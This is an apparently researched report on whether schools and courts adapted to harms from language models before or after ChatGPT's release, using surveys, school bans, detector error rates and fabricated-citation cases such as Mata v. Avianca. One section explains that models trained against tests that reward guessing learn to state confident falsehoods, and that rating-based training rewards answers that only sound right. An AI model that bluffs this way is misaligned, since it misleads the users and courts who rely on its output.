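# Do institutions adapt to AI harms before exposure or only after?

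## How to test whether institutions prepare

A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes new text on request. The best-known product built on one is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. Schools soon had to deal with machine-written homework, courts with citations of cases that do not exist, scientific journals with machine-written papers, and online platforms with automated posts in bulk. Researchers had predicted much of this in print, in some cases years earlier. An institution that hears such a prediction can change its rules, tools or routines before the harm arrives. Whether institutions do this matters to more than the institutions themselves, because AI companies plan their releases on the assumption that society will adjust.

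OpenAI releases a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, so that people can adjust step by step. It calls this approach iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "give society time to adapt" as one reason for it. In the earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it expected a gradual transition to give institutions time to understand what is happening and put regulation in place. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told TIME in 2023, "We can manage this." Within about a year of ChatGPT's launch, the magazine judged that events had so far proved him right.

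Researchers outside the company make a similar assumption. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, recommend releasing models in stages to give society more time to adapt. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, starts from the falling cost of any given ability. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good laptop a couple of years later. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and wants it used to build defences, but concedes that it may turn out too short. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that governments that fail to invest heavily in resilience now will have to take more onerous and less effective measures later.

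These arguments tend to combine two claims. The first is that institutions will prepare if they are told what is coming and given time. The second is that institutions learn by meeting a weak version of a problem before a strong one. Toner's buffer depends on the first claim, and iterative deployment depends mostly on the second. If notice works, a developer should publish what a model can do and then delay its release. If only experience works, delay achieves little and a small early exposure does more good, though somebody has to bear the harm it causes. Present evidence doesn't justify much confidence in either claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

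### Why language models invent facts

In pretraining, the first of two stages in building a language model, developers fit the model to a very large body of text until it assigns sensible probabilities to strings of words. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern they could learn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-source model at the time, for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these, which models usually state with confidence, hallucinations.

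Any pretrained model can be used to classify sentences as true or false, by counting a sentence as true when the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues proved that the model's rate of false sentences is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, give or take two correction terms that are small in cases like birthdays. When nothing in the training text separates true from false, the classifier does badly, so the model must also write falsehoods. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

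The second stage, post-training, should correct this, but developers tune their models against tests that give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". Guessing a date at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so these tests favour models that always answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds that training on human ratings can reward answers that only sound right.

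Legal citations, like birthdays, have a regular format that a model reproduces easily, but a particular combination of names, volume and page may occur in the training text only once or not at all. Invented cases with correctly formatted citations are roughly what the theory predicts.

This was all public when ChatGPT launched. OpenAI's announcement listed "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" among the product's limitations, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* repeated the caveat. Software could also already write passable prose. *Machine Generated Text* (2022), a survey that appeared a month earlier, mentions Jasper, a commercial writing assistant built on OpenAI's older GPT-3 model, and BLOOM, a very large model that anyone could download. The launch on 30 November made this ability free on a web page that took requests in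 ordinary language. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), and few institutions can draft, debate and adopt a rule that quickly. The launch is therefore a good conventional date for when the public got the capability, although students could have paid for machine-written essays earlier.

### Five dates and three results

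The dates of five events are usually enough to test whether an institution prepared. The table below defines them and gives an invented example, a city office that hears appeals against parking fines.

| Date | What it marks | The parking office (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| First specific warning | The first public document to name the harm and the kind of institution it would hit | March 2020: a consultant predicts machine-written appeals in bulk |
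| Exposure | The capability becomes cheap and open to the public that the institution deals with | December 2022: a free chatbot writes passable appeals |
| First widely reported incident | The first real case to get wide press coverage, as distinct from a forecast or a demonstration | April 2023: a newspaper finds 4,000 appeals that rely on a by-law nobody ever passed |
| First formal rule | The first binding change by the institution or its overseer | June 2023: the city demands a by-law number and a signed statement that it is genuine |
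| Routine practice | Most institutions of the kind use the safeguard in daily work | January 2024: most parking offices in the country check by-law numbers before a hearing |

The warning period runs from the first specific warning to exposure, and here it lasted 33 months. The office did not act in that time. It issued its rule six months after exposure and two months after the newspaper story, so this case counts as adaptation only after an incident. If the city had issued the same rule in February 2023, the case would have counted as adaptation after exposure but before an incident. A rule in 2021 would have counted as adaptation before exposure.

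Real cases are messier, mostly because institutions can adopt a rule without following it. Adaptation means a change that reduces the harm, so a rule that clerks ignore doesn't count. The date of the first formal rule is therefore the earliest point at which formal adaptation can have begun, and the date of routine practice is the point by which it had clearly taken hold. If an incident falls between the two dates, a single label would mislead, so the case should be recorded as having a rule before the incident but routine practice only after it. The date of the first rule can also make institutions look better prepared than they were, because one office among several thousand can set it even if the rest do nothing for years.

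The kind of change matters as well as its timing, because an institution can easily make one kind early and another very late. Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptations by the point at which they interrupt a harm. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, defence keeps the use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage after it succeeds. In the parking office, the signed statement is avoidance, since people who lie in it can be punished, and the check of by-law numbers is defence. Reopening the cases that people won with a fictitious by-law would be remedy.

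### The warnings of 2018 to 2022

The obvious starting point is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report published that February by 26 authors from universities, think tanks and OpenAI. They drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford and considered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or seemed plausible within five years. ChatGPT arrived 57 months after the report, so their horizon was about right. They expected AI to make personalised email fraud cheap enough to carry out in bulk, to increase the scale and sophistication of political bots on social media, and to automate the writing of fake news.

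This was a specific warning for online platforms. Brundage and colleagues named them as critical points of control and discussed measures such as tying accounts to an offline identity and limiting how fast an account can post. The report was hardly a warning for schools and courts, because it covers people who deliberately use AI to undermine someone else's security, not pupils who hand in machine-written essays or lawyers who trust false citations.

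Brundage and colleagues also predicted what would prompt limits on access and misuse. They hoped it would be reports like theirs, and otherwise expected the limits to come "in the aftermath of a significant attack or scandal". One example occurred while they were writing. Face-swapped pornographic videos, known as deepfakes, spread on the discussion site Reddit in late 2017, and Reddit and other sites cracked down after substantial media coverage.

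Over the next four years the warnings grew more specific. OpenAI delayed the full version of its GPT-2 model for nine months over fears of abuse, and in May 2020 it described the much larger GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The paper's section on misuse lists spam, "abuse of legal and governmental processes" and "fraudulent academic essay writing". It argues that the supply of people who could write well enough had limited many such activities, and that readers already found several paragraphs of GPT-3's output hard to tell from human prose. Schools thus had a specific warning 30 months before ChatGPT.

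Abuse of legal process fits what happened in courts less closely, since it suggests somebody acting in bad faith. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (December 2021) comes closer because its catalogue includes material harm from false medical or legal information, which can happen to a well-meaning user. By October 2022, *Machine Generated Text* listed academic dishonesty, fake product reviews and toxic spam as established concerns. It described the field's norms as developing slowly while access to ever larger models kept widening.

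These documents named the harms well, but they gave no dates apart from the five-year horizon of 2018, and they appeared where AI researchers and security specialists would read them. A head teacher had no reason to read the misuse section of a machine-learning paper. The date of the first specific warning is therefore when an institution could have known about a harm, which may be much earlier than when anyone there did know.

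### The Collingridge dilemma

An argument David Collingridge made in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) implies that early warning should seldom work. While a technology is young, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that effects show up only when people use a technology at scale, and by then some groups have an interest in keeping it. Legal scholars add a "pacing problem", the structural inability of law to keep up with technical change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to generative AI, where many risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

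The dilemma does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes, especially where a new technology causes harm through a familiar mechanism, as when a new kind of engine emits known pollutants. Control was harder where the harm depended on how people chose to use a technology, and where the technology itself was diffuse and hard to define. Artificial intelligence is one of the article's examples.

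Machine-written text belongs partly in each group. Pupils cheated, spammers sent junk mail and careless lawyers miscited cases long before 2022, so the mechanisms were familiar. The scale depended on how millions of people would use a free tool, which nobody could know in advance. In Collingridge's account, the missing knowledge is chiefly knowledge of the harm, and several of these harms had been described in print by 2020 or 2021. That makes them a favourable test for early warning. An institution that was warned and failed to prepare has a poor excuse if it says it didn't know what machines might do, and a better one if it says it didn't know when.

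Collingridge was also writing about controlling a technology, whereas adaptation leaves the technology alone and changes what surrounds it. A school can change an examination whether or not ChatGPT has 100 million users, so entrenchment is less of an obstacle. Adaptation can still be slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its consequences were widely understood.

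According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge's remedies included keeping options open and choosing technologies that tolerate error. Iterative deployment is partly consistent with this advice because developers proceed in steps and learn from each one. It fits less well with keeping decisions reversible, since a product that gains users as quickly as ChatGPT did is very hard to withdraw.

### The limits of case records

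A dated record shows the order of events and the delay between them. In the parking office, it shows that the warning alone did not produce a rule in time to prevent the first incident. It does not establish that the newspaper story caused the rule. A clerk may have read the consultant's report in 2020 and drafted a rule that went unused until a scandal (a "focusing event" in political science) persuaded the council to approve it. The warning would then have shortened the delay, but the public dates would not reveal this. Measuring the warning's effect would require observing the same office without it. Offices that received no warning are an imperfect substitute because they probably differ in other ways too.

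The incident date can also be wrong, because it depends on when journalists report the problem. If people had been winning appeals with false by-laws since January and nobody had noticed, a rule adopted in February would be wrongly counted as coming before an incident. Errors of this kind make institutions look better prepared than they were.

Selection bias is a more serious problem, and it works in the opposite direction. A harm that an institution prevents leaves little trace. Newspapers don't report that an appeals office received no fictitious by-laws, so anyone who collects cases by searching for incidents will find failures. Schools, courts, journals and platforms come to mind because their trouble with machine-written text was so visible, and a study of those four alone would be biased towards the conclusion that institutions act only after the event.

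An institution that has had no incidents may have been lucky rather than well prepared. When biologists began to splice DNA between organisms in the 1970s, they paused some of the work, assessed the danger and resumed under tighter laboratory protocols. No disaster followed, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* leaves open whether this was good management or luck, and when catastrophes are rare, a few decades without one may settle very little. The harms from machine-written text are small and frequent, so their absence is easier to interpret. A year without false citations in a court system that handles thousands of filings a week would be some evidence that its preparation worked, and stronger evidence if neighbouring courts with no rule had found false citations that same year.

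## Schools and AI-written work, in surveys and blind tests

Few teachers probably saw the warning about essay fraud in the GPT-3 paper of May 2020. The warnings they might have read came later, from people who worked in education.

Nassim Dehouche, who taught business administration at Mahidol University in Thailand, gave an early warning in *Plagiarism in the age of massive Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT-3)* (Dehouche, 2021). Dehouche printed passages that GPT-3 had written on request, and asked who owned such text and how easily people could use it to plagiarise. The public already had some access to the model. Dehouche wanted to create a sense of urgency and accused academics of "present tardiness" in facing the problem. In November 2021, Sarah Elaine Eaton, an education researcher at the University of Calgary, and a colleague told universities that they should worry. In *Artificial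 intelligence is getting better at writing* (Eaton, 2021), they asked whether an essay that is 49% machine-written and 51% human-written counts as original work.

Mike Sharples of the Open University probably reached more people than either. Sharples had co-written a book on computers as story writers and, while looking for ways to promote it, realised that students could use the same software to write essays, as Sharples (2022) explained in an academic journal. A Twitter thread on the subject drew 43,000 engagements. Sharples's blog post for the London School of Economics, *New AI tools that can write student essays* (2022), was online by 19 May 2022, when downes.ca's *AI-generated essays* (2022) quoted it. Its main example was a short essay on "learning styles", with references, which GPT-3 wrote after Sharples typed in the first sentence.

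Sharples also told The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, that teachers and policy makers would first say "we can't change anything" and then look for tools to catch machine-written essays. Sharples expected these tools to fail, apart from obvious checks such as looking up the references. In July, Sharples and Pérez y Pérez (2022) told university staff in *Original essays written in seconds* that the software was already online and cost pennies to use.

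How much notice schools had therefore depends on whose knowledge we count. A specialist could have known 30 months ahead. A university administrator who followed debates about cheating had about a year's notice, and an ordinary teacher with a Twitter account had six months, including some of the summer holidays. Six months is short notice for an institution that settles a year's assessments before the year begins.

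### What schools had done by November 2022

The evidence on preparation before ChatGPT is indirect, but it suggests that schools had done very little. In May 2023, UNESCO published a survey of more than 450 schools and universities, fewer than 10% of which had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI. The sample isn't representative because, as DJS Research's *Less than 10% of educational institutions have formal guidance* (2023) notes, UNESCO drew it from its own networks of associated schools and university chairs. If anything, schools in an international network are likely to be better informed than most.

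American figures from later that year are lower still. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of a nationally representative sample of 231 public school districts, which the research organisation RAND ran between October and December 2023. Only 5% had adopted a policy on students' use of generative AI. Another 31% were working on one, 17% thought their general rules on acceptable computer use already covered it, and the other 47% had no policy and no plans for one.

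ChatGPT's launch can only have pushed these numbers up, so they were no higher before it. If one district in twenty had a policy after a year of headlines, hardly any can have had one in November 2022. Individual teachers may well have changed their assignments earlier, but a teacher can move an essay from homework into the classroom without announcing it or leaving a public record.

### The first blocks and their reversal

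Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York City blocked it in the first week of January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). *New York City Public Schools chancellor reverses ChatGPT restrictions* (Fox News) quotes a spokesperson for New York's education department, who said the city blocked ChatGPT mainly because of concerns about harm to students' learning and about the safety and accuracy of what it wrote.

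New York's block on ChatGPT covered only the district's own devices and networks, and schools could ask for an exemption. The district had added ChatGPT to a list of restricted websites that also included YouTube, Netflix and Roblox. Students could still use ChatGPT on a phone or computer at home, where they write most of their homework, so the block did little to prevent machine-written homework.

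Critics objected within days. Klein (2023), in *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools. Should Other Districts Follow?*, reported that some experts thought other districts would make a huge mistake by copying the ban, though one assessment specialist understood the "knee-jerk reaction". By May the city's schools chancellor, David Banks, agreed with the critics. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, he wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked the technology's potential, and he promised teachers a toolkit and a shared collection of examples. In August the Los Angeles superintendent said the district was also looking into a more permissive policy.

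OpenAI could cite this episode in favour of iterative deployment, since New York overreacted to the tool, talked to its teachers and changed its mind within five months. But the new position did not replace the block with a better safeguard. Banks described students debating the ethics of AI and teachers using it to plan lessons and mark papers, but did not say how schools should set written work now that a machine could do it. The enthusiasm for machine marking didn't last either. New York's March 2026 guidance told teachers never to use AI to assign grades, as The Star's *In NYC classes, teachers can use AI to plan* (2026) reported.

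### Telling machine writing from student writing

A school that keeps setting essays as homework needs some way to find out who wrote them. The first judgments of AI-written essays were impressions. On 7 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's launch, Plagiarism Today's *Why Teachers Are Worried About AI* (2022) reported an opinion that one machine-written essay was of graduate standard and would probably have earned a B+ or better. A grade from someone who knows a machine wrote the essay is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether an ordinary marker with a large pile of essays would have noticed anything.

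A blind test, in which the judges aren't told which texts come from a machine, comes closer to that situation. Researchers had begun to test detection before ChatGPT existed. For *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, posted in October 2022, they had GPT-3 and an older model, T5, reword passages from student theses, scientific articles and Wikipedia. They then tested how well 105 people, six detection programs and one commercial plagiarism checker could detect the reworded passages. They started from the view that a plagiarist could already produce paraphrases "indistinguishable from original work".

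Ordinary plagiarism software compares an essay with a large collection of existing texts and reports the passages that match. It fails on a newly generated essay because there is nothing to match. An AI detector has to judge the style instead, by estimating how likely it is that a model would have chosen those words, so it can give a teacher only a probability. A teacher can show a student the source of a copied paragraph, but a detector provides no source to examine, which leaves the student with no obvious way to answer.

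Even a small error rate can lead a school to accuse many innocent students. A school might receive 20,000 essays a year, 2,000 of them machine-written. A detector that catches 90% of the machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would produce 1,800 correct accusations and 180 false ones, or one false accusation in eleven. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the honest essays, 900 accusations would be false, a third of the total. This share rises as cheating becomes rarer, because more of the essays are honest. A school that punishes students based on a detector's score will therefore punish some innocent students without knowing which ones.

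In a 2025 RAND survey, about half of students worried that someone would falsely accuse them of using AI to cheat, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace* (2026).

Sharples's exception about references has held up better logically, since a teacher can look up a source and find that it doesn't exist. However, the check catches only careless cheats, because it can't flag an essay whose references are real.

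### Use and preparation since 2023

Several surveys allow a rough comparison between how fast students took up AI and how fast schools prepared. RAND asked district officials whether they had given teachers any training in generative AI. *More Teachers Than Ever Before Are Trained on AI* (Banerji, 2025) describes the second wave, which covered about 300 districts. The trade newspaper Education Week first asked teachers a similar question in 2023. Education Week (2025) and *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (Heubeck, 2026) report its later surveys.

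The longest series of student surveys comes from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank that surveys full-time undergraduates in the UK with sponsorship from Kortext, an education technology company. HEPI (2025) reports the results of the first two waves, and HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026) reports those of the third. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) summarise the third wave in *New HEPI and Kortext Report*, and Durham University's *HEPI survey says AI use is now "near universal" amongst students* adds that the fieldwork took place in December 2025.

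| When | Source | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 (published) | DJS Research on UNESCO's survey | Over 450 schools and universities worldwide | Fewer than 10% had a policy or formal guidance |
| 2023 | Education Week | US teachers | 13% had received some AI training |
| Autumn 2023 | Diliberti and colleagues | 231 US districts | 23% had trained teachers |
| 2024 | HEPI | UK undergraduates | 66% used AI, 53% for assessments |
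| Autumn 2024 | Banerji on RAND's survey | About 300 US districts | 48% had trained teachers |
| October 2024 | Education Week | US teachers | 42% had received some AI training |
| February 2025 (published) | HEPI | 1,041 UK undergraduates | 92% used AI, 88% for assessments |
| Spring 2025 | eSchool News on RAND's survey | US principals and district leaders | 45% of principals reported an AI policy; 35% of district leaders said their students got training |
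| Autumn 2025 | Education Week | 693 US educators | 50% of teachers had received some AI training |
| December 2025 | Stephenson and Armstrong | 1,054 UK undergraduates | 95% used AI, 94% for assessed work |
| February–March 2026 | Heubeck | 651 US teachers | 58% had received some AI training |

Nearly all British undergraduates were using AI within about three years of the launch, by which time a little over half of American schoolteachers had been trained in it. The two groups are hard to compare, but the figures for American students point the same way. RAND's surveys of the 2024–25 school year, which covered more than 16,000 people in eight groups, found that 54% of students used AI for schoolwork, up by more than 15 percentage points on the year before, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025).

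Districts also did less than they intended. In autumn 2023, 23% had trained teachers and another 37% planned to do so before the school year ended, which would have brought the total to 60%. A year later, the actual figure was 48%. RAND's projection that nearly three-quarters of districts would have trained their teachers by autumn 2025 also relied on districts' stated plans, so it is probably too high by a similar margin. High-poverty districts were less likely to have trained teachers, at 39% in autumn 2024 compared with about 67% of low-poverty districts.

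HEPI's 94% covers any use of AI for assessed work, including asking a chatbot to explain a theorem before writing an essay on it, though it is often misread as a rate of cheating. In the 2025 wave, students mainly used AI to explain concepts, summarise articles and suggest research ideas. Survey figures also depend heavily on who answers. In RAND's separate panel of young people, which includes college students, 48% used AI for homework in May 2025, a few points below the 54% in RAND's school survey from about the same time. *AI for homework* (eSchool News, 2026) reports that the panel's figure had risen to 62% by December.

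Training is an even looser measure of preparation. Diliberti and colleagues interviewed 11 district leaders in the winter of 2023–24, and nine said they were putting more effort into helping teachers use AI than into rules for students. A year later RAND interviewed 14 leaders who were running training. All but one had made it voluntary, and several wanted to move staff away from a "cheating-centered mentality". A district counts as trained in the survey if its teachers spent an afternoon learning to draft lesson plans with a chatbot. Such training may be useful, but it doesn't address machine-written homework, so it isn't adaptation to that harm.

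RAND also weighted its sample to represent districts, so a rural district with 300 pupils counts about as much as a city district with 300,000. The result measures how many administrations had acted, not how many children their actions reached.

### Changes to assessment, and the restrictions of 2026

The harm from machine-written essays falls when teachers change the work they set or the way they judge it. Evidence that they have made such changes is thinner than evidence about training. In *Assessment and integrity in the age of essay-writing artificial intelligence*, the University of Sydney told its academics that they needed to "radically rethink" teaching and assessment. The best sign that universities have changed their assessments comes from the third wave of HEPI's survey, in which 65% of students said that assessments had changed significantly in response to AI. But that figure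 relies on students' impressions and covers opposite kinds of change, such as bringing back handwritten exams and inviting students to use a chatbot.

American schools appear to be further behind. Heubeck reports that a specialist at the teacher-training organisation ISTE+ASCD wanted schools to start asking several questions in 2026, including how teachers could do "process-based assessment", which considers a pupil's thinking along the way as well as the finished work. By September 2026, four in five American students were using AI for schoolwork and half of schools still had no AI policy, according to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual review of the field. Only 6% of teachers called their school's policy clear (Constantin, 2026, *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear*).

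New York's school district tried to write a clear AI policy. Its March 2026 draft sorted uses of AI by risk, like a traffic light, and put almost all student use in the yellow category, which left the decision to individual teachers. Parents objected so strongly that the district shelved the draft. The chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that it had "missed the mark".

On 2 September the city announced a much stricter policy, a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI from nursery classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade, when pupils are about 13 (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). It affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the total. High schools may run five pilot schemes for at most 50,000 students, under a trained teacher and with strict time limits, such as 15 minutes a week for Quill, an essay-reading tool. Every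 high school student will take two 45-minute lessons a year on AI and its risks. Teachers may still use AI for planning.

Los Angeles went further a few hours later and barred all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices for the school year. Until then, students 13 and older could use approved tools after completing a digital citizenship course, according to K-12 Dive. The announcement surprised even members of the school board, LAist reported. In Chicago, school board candidates were signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

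These restrictions resemble the blocks of 2022 and 2023, but this time the cities acted after nearly four years of experience and under pressure from organised parents and teachers. New York has also set up a coalition to study the results and publish recommendations. The main target has shifted too. New York City Public Schools tells families that generative AI can help students "bypass thinking they need to do themselves", and most of the new rules concern software that schools themselves hand out. Neither city can stop a 15-year-old from having a chatbot write an essay at home. Even on school computers, the rules are hard to enforce because companies now build AI into so many ordinary programs. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, concluded that such a ban is technically very difficult.

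### Could teachers have prepared for a tool they had not used?

Teachers can fairly argue that people don't redesign exams around a tool they have never used, and surveys partly support them. In autumn 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT's launch, 9% of the 1,020 teachers whom Diliberti and colleagues surveyed had never heard of AI tools, and 44% had heard of them but never used one. District leaders complained that states and professional bodies had given them no guidance, and that webinars achieved little because most staff knew too little to follow them. One wondered how to write a policy for something "eternally redefining itself". When training began, some districts started with "play" sessions in which teachers tried a chatbot. This closely resembles the learning by experience that iterative deployment assumes.

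The defence is weaker than it looks, both for 2022 and afterwards. GPT-3 was already available, and one curious member of staff could have seen what Sharples had seen for a few pennies. The most obvious safeguards also require little knowledge of AI. Having pupils write under supervision or explain their essays aloud protects against ChatGPT in much the same way as it does against help from an older sister or an essay mill, a business that writes students' essays for money. Plagiarism Today pointed out in ChatGPT's first week that universities had worried about essay mills for decades.

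Unfamiliarity does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because schools were slow to adapt even after teachers got to know the tools. A survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, found that 85% of teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year, but only about half had received any training or information about it from their school, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). PACE, a Californian education policy centre, interviewed the state's districts in 2026 and similarly found that individual use was often ahead of any common policy.

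Time and money explain the later delay better. AI training competes with everything else teachers need to cover on their training days, and half of the 14 leaders RAND interviewed in 2024 struggled to find a trainer who knew the subject. Supervised writing takes up lesson time, and oral questioning takes far longer than marking written work. A longer warning would have helped only if schools had used it to find those hours, and there is little sign that any tried in the 30 months they had. I think not having used ChatGPT was a reasonable excuse for a poor policy in January 2023, but it is a weak one for having no policy in 2026.

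### The five dates for schools

| Date | Schools and universities |
|---|---|
| First specific warning | May 2020, in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper; 2021 for academics, from Dehouche; May 2022 for teachers in general, from Sharples |
| Exposure | 30 November 2022, although cheap tools were online by July 2022 |
| First widely reported incident | Early December 2022, when the press reported students' admissions |
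| First formal rule | December 2022, the Los Angeles block |
| Routine practice | Perhaps late 2025 for changed assessment in British universities; not yet reached in American schools by September 2026 |

The incident and the first rule fall within the same month, too close together to say with confidence that one prompted the other. Some of the students who admitted to using AI in the first week had probably used it before ChatGPT, through tools few teachers knew about. New York's block clearly came after the press reports. Schools count as adapting after exposure on either date, and judging them by the first rule makes their response look better than it was, because the two largest American districts had moved away from their blocks by the following autumn.

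## Courts and fabricated citations, in case records

Unlike schools, which had to work out a safeguard against machine-written essays, courts already had one against false citations, because lawyers have a duty to check the law they cite. In US federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every filing. By signing, they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law supports their arguments, or that they have a serious case for changing it. Judges can punish violations. In 2012 the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest association of US lawyers, added a comment to its model rules of conduct that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Most states later adopted the comment.

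Neither duty mentions AI or needs to, because a lawyer who files a citation to a case that does not exist has failed to make a reasonable inquiry, whether a chatbot or a trainee made it up. Lawyers can easily check a citation by looking it up in a legal database and reading the result.

Lawyers had some notice that they would need to check AI output, from the December 2021 catalogue of AI risks and from OpenAI's caveat at ChatGPT's launch. Within weeks of the launch, users were reporting that ChatGPT made up references, which later caused problems for scientific journals.

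### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a personal injury, and Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim. Mata's lawyers filed their response in March 2023. They had used ChatGPT for the research because, they said, their firm's subscription to a legal database gave them limited access to federal cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, records that the response included at least six nonexistent decisions with invented quotations. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly came from a federal appeals court.

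Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find the cases. When the judge, P. Kevin Castel, also asked about them, Mata's lawyers could have found the problem in an afternoon at a law library, but they stood by the cases and submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more bogus citations.

The press began covering the case in late May. On 22 June Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "acts of conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court, and faulted them for standing by the fake opinions when they could have corrected the record. He also wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", using a phrase from Rule 11 (Hicks 2026, *How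 to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Castel needed no new rule to punish the lawyers, but the existing one had not stopped them, and the court learned of the problem because the other side had checked the citations.

The case also caused a small accident, described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Castel attached a copy of the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, took in the full text anyway and added links from it to other fake cases. Within days both companies had replaced the text with an image that had no searchable text or links. They now put a warning above any decision that discusses invented citations and try to keep the fake citations free of links. By June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, while only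 one had cited the fake *Varghese*, as a cautionary example. Two companies could fix this problem for everyone, but keeping fake citations out of court filings depends on many more people.

### The rules that followed

Individual judges acted first. A federal trial judge can issue a standing order, which applies to every case in that judge's courtroom. Within days of the press reports, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas ordered lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a human had checked any AI-generated text. Other judges wrote orders with different aims, such as protecting confidential information. The Texas Lawbook, a legal news site, warned that the differences among the orders would cause inefficiency and confusion.

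The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, then proposed a rule much like Starr's for its own filings. The draft, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule*, would have required filers to certify that they had not used generative AI, or that a human had reviewed all the text it generated, including citations and legal analysis. A contributor to The Texas Lawbook called the proposal "largely redundant of existing rules" and expected it to produce side disputes about the use of AI. The court dropped the plan in 2024 after lawyers objected, announcing the decision in one sentence in *Court Action on Proposed AI Rule*.

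In July 2024 the ABA issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, quotes the opinion's instruction that managing lawyers "must establish clear policies" on the use of such tools. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In June 2025 the High Court in England ruled on invented cases in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, holding that guidance alone was not enough and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical measures.

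Most binding rules for whole courts came in 2026. On 28 May, Florida's Supreme Court amended its Rule 2.515 to require lawyers to certify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately (Mills 2026, *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515*). Connecticut's state judges adopted a similar requirement for anything that AI produces, including evidence, and threatened to end the cases of people who ignore it (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). But federal judiciary officials are reportedly close to shelving their attempt to write national rules on AI, partly because they struggled to define AI (Law360, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*).

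The Tenth Circuit, the appeals court in Denver, became the first federal appeals court with its own rule on AI. According to its *FRAP and Local Rules*, the court opened the draft for comment on 18 September 2026 and published the final version on 20 November, to take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawyers and people without lawyers may still use AI, but they must certify that a human has checked that every cited authority exists, the quotations are accurate and the decisions support the argument. According to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026), the court can respond to a breach by treating the affected issue as waived, striking the document or dismissing the appeal. It can also impose fines and make the offender pay some of the other side's legal fees.

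### Whether the number of cases is rising or falling

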